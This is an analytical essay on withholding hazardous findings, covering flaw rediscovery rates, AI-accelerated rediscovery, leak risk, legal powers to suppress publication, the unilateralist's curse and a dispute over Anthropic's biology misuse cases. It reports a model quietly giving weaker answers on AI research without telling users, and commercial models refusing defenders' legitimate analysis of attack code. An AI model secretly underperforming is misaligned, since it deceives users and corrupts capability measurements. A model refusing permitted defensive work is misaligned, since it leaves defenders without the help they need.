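Rediscovery is easier to study than leaks, at least for software flaws, because researchers can check whether two people reported the same flaw. The usual reference figures still come from two 2017 studies, although people did most of the searching for flaws then.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, is about zero-day exploits. In slides presented at Black Hat, a security conference, Ablon reported that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average and that the chance of someone else finding a given flaw was 5.7 per cent a year. She cautioned that the second figure depends heavily on the length of time examined.

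RAND's data allow a rough test of the assumption that rates are constant. If they were, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter of exploits lasted less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer. These figures are quite close, with a slightly wider spread, as one would expect if some flaws are easier to find than others. The test is indirect because software upgrades also incidentally made some exploits useless.

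*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8 per cent in Chrome and 21.9 per cent in Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. That could be because several people start searching the same code at the same time, and partly because makers fix reported flaws, after which nobody has a reason to report them again.

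These figures come from a revision in October 2017. In the first version, published that July, Herr and colleagues found a rate as high as 19.6 per cent for 2016. They had relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates, but many of those reports came from Google's testing software, and others came from one person reporting the same bug twice. After checking the records by hand, they lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

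The two studies' rediscovery rates aren't directly comparable because they measured different things. RAND's 5.7 per cent is the yearly chance of rediscovery for exploits in use in hacking operations. The 12.7 per cent is the share of publicly reported flaws that ever had a second finder on record, which leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can turn a minor flaw into a working attack when less skilled groups can't, so the groups aren't always looking for the same flaws.

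The example's rediscovery rate, 0.3 a year, is about five times RAND's. The next table shows that this choice matters a great deal. It keeps the other invented rates and the same two defences, one ready in three months and the other in 18 months.

| Rediscovery rate | Perfect secrecy: exposure within a year | Wide sharing: exposure before the defence | Narrow sharing: exposure before the defence |
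|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 (RAND's 5.7% a year) | 6% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 41% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 63% | 50% | 80% |

If rediscovery happens at the rate RAND reported in 2017, the small group is much safer than the large one, because outsiders are unlikely to rediscover the finding in the 18 months the small group needs. If rediscovery happens about once a year, outsiders will probably get there before the small group finishes, and a large group that finishes quickly is safer. A holder who still plans around RAND's rate will therefore share too narrowly if AI has made rediscovery several times faster.

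### How AI shortens the exclusive period

Two groups of cryptographers recently used the same AI model to reach the same result within hours of each other, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from copying an encrypted message into two readable versions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried it a couple of years earlier without success. This time he gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and let the model work for two hours at a time, checking and redirecting it in between. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of the University of California, put the same model into a custom system that proposes solutions and criticises them. They submitted their paper three hours and 18 minutes before Ragavan, who had started about two weeks earlier.

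The teams weren't fully independent, because Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute that month. Another group had also published essentially the same encryption scheme earlier in the year, so the new work was proving how secure it was. Neither paper has been peer reviewed, though two specialists found the results convincing. Journalists also write about coincidences like this one rather than the many problems that only one team solves.

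Even so, the case suggests how AI might change *r*. Ragavan had failed on his own, and the two teams had the same question and access to the same model. Ananth said he had been expecting this kind of overlap because "everybody has access to it". If a question and a widely available model are enough, then announcing that a withheld finding exists could raise the rate of rediscovery, because outsiders would then know which question to ask. Several organisations found the PHP flaws of August 2026 in separate searches, which fits this pattern.

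Holders of a finding that came from a restricted model face a further deadline, the release of an equally capable open-weight model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites July 2026 figures from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyberattack as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

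The release of an open-weight model that can reproduce the finding would make the rediscovery rate, *r*, jump. Suppose this happens after six months and raises *r* from 0.06 to 1.0. The narrow group, which needs 18 months to finish its defence, now faces a 68 per cent chance of exposure before then. The wide group finishes three months before the release, so its chance stays at 37 per cent.

AISI's lag does not measure how long it takes someone to repeat a particular finding. Commey points out that part of the evidence comes from internal tests for which AISI hasn't published each model's results, and that the longer simulated attacks cover only a few networks. To repeat a finding, someone also has to run the model on the right problem. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, its large open-weight model, so most people could not run it on their own computers. But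 an attempt can be very cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Who gains when a finding comes out?

Defenders may learn as much from exposed findings as attackers do, but the calculation so far has counted exposure only as a harm. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much defenders gain depends on the same two factors and three more: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

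Knowledge of software flaws usually favours defenders, because a patch removes the flaw completely and can be distributed over the internet. Other findings favour defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help it build better bunkers.

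Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI research to resemble the locks more than the software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection isn't a sure remedy either. The builders of Grover, an AI system that wrote fake news, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing in 2020, mainly about AI that imitates people. A flaw that an AI model finds in a web server is still a software flaw, so their reasons for publishing software flaws still apply.

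Their most useful idea for planning is a "Goldilocks zone" of ability: a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not skilled enough to make it themselves. Different parts of a finding have different zones. The scientific insight helps highly capable people who came close to finding it themselves, working code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who couldn't afford to train a model. AI probably extends the zone at the bottom, because people with little skill can use more of what they read, and shrinks it at the top, because skilled people can discover more for themselves.

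Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make, since restraint is impossible if every team uses the others as a reason to publish. That is a sensible rule for publication, but someone building a defence still has to plan for the actual rediscovery rate, including rediscoveries by less restrained colleagues.

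### Whom does withholding delay?

Restricting a finding can also hold back defenders. Commey's paper studies this for AI models by comparing two groups that are denied access. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, find a substitute at a rate λ<sub>S</sub>, by developing one, stealing one or buying access through a middleman. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, find one at a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. While the restriction lasts, adversaries have the capability for longer on average than defenders if and only if λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>.

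Releasing the model helps a group only if it doesn't already have a substitute. The chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year release would have a 39 per cent chance of bringing something new to adversaries and a 50 per cent chance of doing so for defenders. A third group, opportunists, would never go to the trouble of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. In the paper, they often tip the balance back towards restriction.

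Defenders at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its systems. They tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. They finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody compared the models under controlled conditions, so the case doesn't show how much the refusals hindered the defenders.

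A developer can try to get the best of both by giving selected defenders an early copy and everyone else a copy later. If defenders install their protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ))

With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Making it longer hardly helps, because even an endless window would succeed only 11.1 per cent of the time.

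Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, but they can be included in the formula for the exclusive period by adding the rate of leaks to adversaries to λ<sub>S</sub>. At the paper's baseline, where defenders take about five months on average and the window lasts 1.72 years, they finish before it closes 72 per cent of the time. Adding the wide group's 1.8 leaks and thefts a year reduces this to 48 per cent. Adding the narrow group's reduces it only to 71 per cent, though a narrow group would protect fewer systems.

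Commey's paper also ranks four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 18.3 per cent of them, but this share ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent depending on how widely the assumptions were allowed to vary. The share rose from 2.5 per cent where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2 per cent where it was highest. Commey took none of the inputs from data and says the shares are not probabilities, so they can't settle which policy is right. They do suggest that a developer should find out how many people would opportunistically misuse a release before debating what foreign spies can already do.

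### How much does a leaked finding add?

If attackers would soon make a finding themselves, keeping it secret is less useful and a leak does less harm. An attacker who would rediscover it at a rate of 0.3 a year gains an average head start of 3.3 years from a leak today, but only one year at a rate of 1.0 a year.

A leak also matters less if the people it reaches can't use it. The best evidence on this in biology is a randomised trial of AI help, run in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

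Those percentages represent about four people against five, far too few to rule out a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

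The trial tested general advice rather than possession of a particular withheld finding, so it is only indirect evidence about leaks. Its results suggest that written help, even when patient and interactive, doesn't easily turn a beginner into a virologist. It didn't test trained virologists who lack one method, and Shevlane and Dafoe's argument implies that a leak would help them most.

Software is different because a leak can release a finished tool, as happened with EternalBlue. Anyone who must share a software flaw widely should therefore share a description of it and withhold the code.

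### Planning for the leak

No holder can reduce the rate of exposure to zero, so it makes sense to limit the damage a leak does. The obvious first step is to have fewer recipients, though some add more risk than others. In the example, an organisation with 50 readers adds 0.045 a year to the rate of exposure. That raises the narrow group's rate by 12 per cent, so the organisation is worth admitting only if it would bring the 18-month defence forward by about two months. It raises the wide group's rate by only 2 per cent, so two days would be enough. Lists of recipients grow because each new name is easy to justify once the list is long, so it is better to object while the list is still short.

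RAND suggests giving recipients slightly different copies so that a leak can be traced, which may also discourage people from leaking. This doesn't stop hackers or rediscovery, and a careful leaker can avoid being traced by rewording a short finding. Tracing helps most when many people have access. If it halved the rate at which people leak, the chance of exposure within a year would fall from 88 to 80 per cent with wide sharing, but only from 31 to 30 per cent with narrow sharing.

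Expiry dates may do more to limit exposure. Suppose the wide group finishes its defence in three months, after which everyone outside a core of 50 people and two organisations deletes the files. The chance of exposure by the end of the year is then 55 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if everybody keeps them. That assumes people delete their copies and don't pass on what they remember, so an expiry date works better for a large dataset than for a one-line idea. It helps little with the defence itself, because users may not have installed it by then. Commey would tie an early-access window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, and would reopen the decision if a new open-weight model appeared or promised protections did not arrive.

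Preparing the defence before sharing widely is probably the most valuable measure. Suppose a small group can write and test a fix in six months, and a large one then needs a month to install it everywhere. The chance of exposure before the work is finished would be about 30 per cent, compared with 41 or 42 per cent when a single group does everything. Microsoft and the DNA-screening companies did something like this with the redesigned toxins, putting the first fixes in place before the wider industry heard about the problem.

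A small group can also write the public warning in advance, include any temporary protection users can apply themselves, and decide who may release it without a meeting. PHP's maintainers had already finished a patch when word of the software's flaws got out, so they could release it a day early. If no defence against a finding is possible, its holders have only the first and third measures, which are telling very few people and deleting every copy that nobody needs.

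## Who has the authority to withhold, and what does withholding cost?

Limiting a finding to a short list of recipients protects it only if nobody else who has it publishes it. Most of the people and organisations that make decisions about hazardous findings can withhold their own copies, but few can stop others from publishing.

| Decider | What they can compel | Where the power ends |
|---|---|---|
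| Authors | Little beyond their own silence | Another team with the same result owes them nothing |
| Journals | Cuts, as a condition of publication | Authors can go to another journal or post the paper online |
| Funders | Conditions on the work, on pain of losing the grant | Laboratories that don't need the money |
| Companies | Silence from staff under contract, and the removal of users from their services | Competitors, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model |
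| Non-profit custodians such as IBBIS | Whatever recipients promised when they signed | Anyone who didn't sign |
| Governments | Secrecy, with prison as a penalty, for some kinds of finding | Most findings that private money paid for, and other countries |

Authors have more practical power than the table suggests because they act first, often before anyone else knows the finding exists. Journals have less power than they used to. In February 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, announced that they would sometimes change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. Such decisions mattered more when scientists needed a journal to reach readers. Some preprint servers also screen for dangerous material, but authors can avoid screening by posting a paper on a personal website.

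### What American law can stop

American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Officials who want to suppress a scientific finding therefore need a specific legal power, and each existing power leaves a large gap.

Classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't simply classify what a private company has discovered with its own money. For science the government funds, National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, tells agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. This means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, agencies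 are supposed to classify the work, and they may not impose a milder restriction unless a statute provides for one. This protects universities from informal pressure, but it also leaves little room for controlled access, which lies between classification and open publication. The directive helps explain why officials could only ask for cuts to the bird flu papers in 2011.

**Atomic secrecy** goes much further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning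 that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran its article in November. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

**Invention secrecy orders** also reach private work. Under a 1951 law, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to disclosure, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. Roughly 6,000 have been in force in recent years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. The government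 withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested. Because the process begins with a patent application, it misses researchers who don't want a patent or have already published.

**Export controls** cover the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and explaining it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can also count as an export. Because of the exemption for published research, which complicated the plan to redact the bird flu papers, a scientist can post some methods for the whole world to read without a licence, yet might need one to send the same method privately to one colleague overseas after agreeing to keep it confidential. That is the wrong way round for anyone who wants to run a controlled-access scheme. (Dutch officials were stricter with Fouchier, and required a licence for the manuscript itself.)

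Courts have not settled how far export rules can restrict publication. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption software without a licence. An appeals court panel sided with him in 1999, treating his source code as protected speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

Export controls work faster against a service than against a paper. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that, after the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models, the company prepared to restore Claude Fable 5 worldwide because the government had lifted the controls. Officials could not have recalled a published article and then reissued it.

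### A Chinese rule on software flaws

China regulates the disclosure of software flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They may not release tools for exploiting it, or share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

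Most of this resembles the customs that Western researchers follow voluntarily, but the state learns of flaws early and controls who else abroad may hear of them. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in the widely used open-source software Log4j to its American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to the government promptly. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules were probably helping Chinese state hackers to obtain zero-days. The Chinese rules inform the government of new flaws, unlike the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which applies only to flaws the government already has.

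### The unilateralist's curse

Judge Warren's order bound *The Progressive* but not Hansen. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 as the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several people hold the same finding, all of them mean well, and any one of them can publish it. Each estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. The finding comes out if even one person's estimate favours publication, so the most optimistic holder decides for everyone. That person is also likely to have overestimated the value of publishing. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the finding too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

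If release would be harmful, and each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If five people hold a finding and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent. With 20 holders it is 88 per cent. Adding even careful people raises the risk, because each still makes an occasional mistake. The calculation assumes the holders' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same adviser, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 10 per cent.

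Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The holders could pool their evidence and talk until they agree, or defer to a vote or to one chosen person. If the five decide by majority vote, a harmful release requires at least three of them to be wrong, and its chance falls from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

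Holders who can't confer, perhaps because they don't know who else has the finding, can still demand stronger reasons before publishing. To reduce the chance that at least one of the five errs to 10 per cent, each would have to cut their own chance of error from 10 per cent to about 2. This is relevant to AI-assisted discoveries because four organisations found the PHP flaws separately.

Deferring to the group works badly if the group is too cautious. Suppose publication would do good, but each of the five recognises this only 40 per cent of the time. If any one of them can publish, the finding is published 92 per cent of the time, compared with only 32 per cent under a majority vote. Discussion may not help if everyone has the same reason to be timid, such as fear of blame.

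The Tuskegee syphilis study shows how badly a group can judge. A panel of doctors reviewed it in 1969 and recommended continuing. Peter Buxtun, a health-service employee whose internal objections had failed, took the story to the press, and the study ended in 1972. Disclosure carried little danger of misuse because the secret was misconduct, not a hazardous finding. Someone with a hazardous finding about a pathogen should be much more hesitant to overrule colleagues. But always deferring to the group would have been wrong in Buxtun's case, and people used to secrecy have trouble noticing when it is doing harm.

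### What withholding costs

Withheld results are hard to check, and an outside reviewer's findings can be embarrassing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey's size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right. METR published its original review beside the updated one, so readers can see what it thought before the company made changes. Most withheld evidence never gets this kind of scrutiny, so readers cannot tell whether it is sound.

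Withholding also keeps knowledge from people who would use it for protection. The NSA's silence about EternalBlue left Microsoft's customers exposed for years. Restrictions on AI models can similarly hold back ordinary biologists. According to TNW's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, even after Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions, the model still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, so professionals in those fields couldn't yet use it for their work. Anthropic defends its very broad initial restrictions on the grounds that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined them. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but it is less comforting to a vaccine researcher who doesn't know when vetted access will arrive. Such access also tends to reach well-connected institutions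 first.

A holder can also use danger as an excuse for commercial secrecy, which is hard to detect because both motives often lead to the same restriction. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly redirected risky questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. But Fortune (2026) reports that the model would answer some requests for help with AI research less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

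A company worried about AI systems speeding up their own development has a safety reason to restrict its model's help with AI research. It may also have a commercial reason, because some of its customers build competing systems. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. An invisible restriction is especially hard to challenge because the people affected don't know about it. It could also corrupt research, since someone measuring the model's skill at AI research might unknowingly record deliberately weakened answers.

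A few companies increasingly make these decisions. A government must cite a legal power, however broad, to classify a paper, and authors rejected by one journal can submit elsewhere. But an AI company can change overnight what its model will discuss, under its own terms of service. It also sees its customers' research in progress, before journals and most funders do.

### The dispute over Anthropic's biology cases

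In September 2026, Anthropic drew on its view of customers' work to describe five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

| The work | Claude's part in it | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible, for work at a military institute | Later edited the project's research papers | Blocked the application |
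| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the researcher on older, weaker models |
| A grant application on how viruses of the smallpox family evade immunity | Drafted it in about an hour | None, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, and software to optimise them | Helped to develop both | Little |
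| The redesign of toxins for a state research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Little |

The company banned the accounts it had linked to the work. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and most of the detail about agents and techniques, partly to avoid spreading hazardous information and partly out of fairness to the scientists. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote, and naming them could have put them in danger. It also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

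Some specialists read the cases as a serious warning. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before its release. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Weber calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Monarez saw real-world evidence of bad actors using AI covertly. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the attempts and publishing them, but complained that it had done so voluntarily and that no American policy required such checks.

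Others thought that Anthropic had made normal science look sinister. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Researchers often put naturally occurring mutations into a suitable virus, or a harmless stand-in, to learn what the mutations do. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that the pathogens already circulate and threaten public health, and that the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz said that nobody could determine from the published cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. He would want to know the scientists' publication records, their funding and their institutions' affiliations, most of which Anthropic withheld.

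The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about what the users' efforts to hide imply. Wain-Hobson objects that the critics barely mentioned these efforts, though all five cases involved concealment or getting round controls. He doesn't think conscientious researchers behave this way. Koblentz allows that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but says it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An unnamed biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

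The critics have the better argument about disguised accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so an honest scientist there has to evade the same controls as a dishonest one, and the evasion reveals little about whether a scientist is honest. But regional restrictions don't explain why the researcher in the toxin case told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports, although fear of competitors might.

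It is also hard to judge how unusual the five cases were. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but Gounder points out that the company didn't say how many of the efforts caused concern.

One scientist quoted in *Science* worried that a company like Anthropic had the power to decide that a type of research was dangerous and "just shut it down". The chikungunya case suggests that this power is limited. The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban, then changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to other models. Anthropic could withdraw its own help, with some difficulty, but it couldn't stop the research from continuing. It may have more influence over opinion, since nobody outside the company can check its account of the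 cases against the original conversations.

A government reviewer with legal access could examine evidence that a company withholds. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for official review of new models to replace the current voluntary consultations between companies and federal agencies. Official review would give someone outside the company authority over the evidence, but public critics like Andersen and Koblentz would still have to take the reviewer's word.

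### A written procedure for deciding

Navaie's July 2026 code for AI safety research contains a procedure meant to stop "information hazard" from becoming an excuse for hiding whatever a laboratory would prefer to hide. It has five parts:

1. **Named reviewers.** A committee of at least three people decides: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. A company can use its own safety team in place of the expert if the knowledge is proprietary. It must still name an external reviewer if the study claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims that would justify deploying a system, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.
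2. **A written template.** The committee records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how harmful that would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk. It also records the level of disclosure and the date or condition for reconsidering it. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction.
3. **A disclosure level.** The material can be public, public with redactions, available to vetted outsiders, or due for release later.
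4. **A public log.** An entry gives the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of those who signed.
5. **Appeals.** Others can argue that a restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A new committee then decides, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

Anthropic's biology cases are a good test of the procedure, although they weren't AI safety research in Navaie's sense. The company already publicly lists the kinds of detail it withheld and gives its reasons. The procedure would add the names of the people who approved the withholding, a date for reconsidering it, and a way for Koblentz to object. If the committee chose vetted access, a few specialists could see the institutions' names and report whether the company's suspicions seemed justified.

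The procedure should therefore help most with unverifiable results and with restrictions that last because everyone has forgotten them. It would also make commercial secrecy harder to disguise, since somebody would have to sign a description of a plausible misuser. However, the public may still be unable to tell which motive decided a case, because Navaie uses the same four levels to protect trade secrets and the log needs only a basic rationale.

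Defenders who aren't on the vetted list would remain uninformed. They might learn from the log that something relevant exists, but attackers would learn it too. Companies would also keep most of their power, because they would convene the committees and could decline to adopt the code. Naming reviewers makes them answerable, but a list of their names would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

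The procedure could reduce the unilateralist's curse within a team, but that depends on the voting rule, which Navaie doesn't specify. Suppose again that each person wrongly judges a release safe one time in ten. If a majority of three decides, the committee makes that mistake 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three must sign before a restriction takes effect, any one of them can force publication, and the rate is 27 per cent, which is worse than leaving the decision to one person. Even with majority voting, a committee can't bind another team. If five teams had the same finding and each had its own committee, at least one would wrongly release it about 13 per cent of the time.
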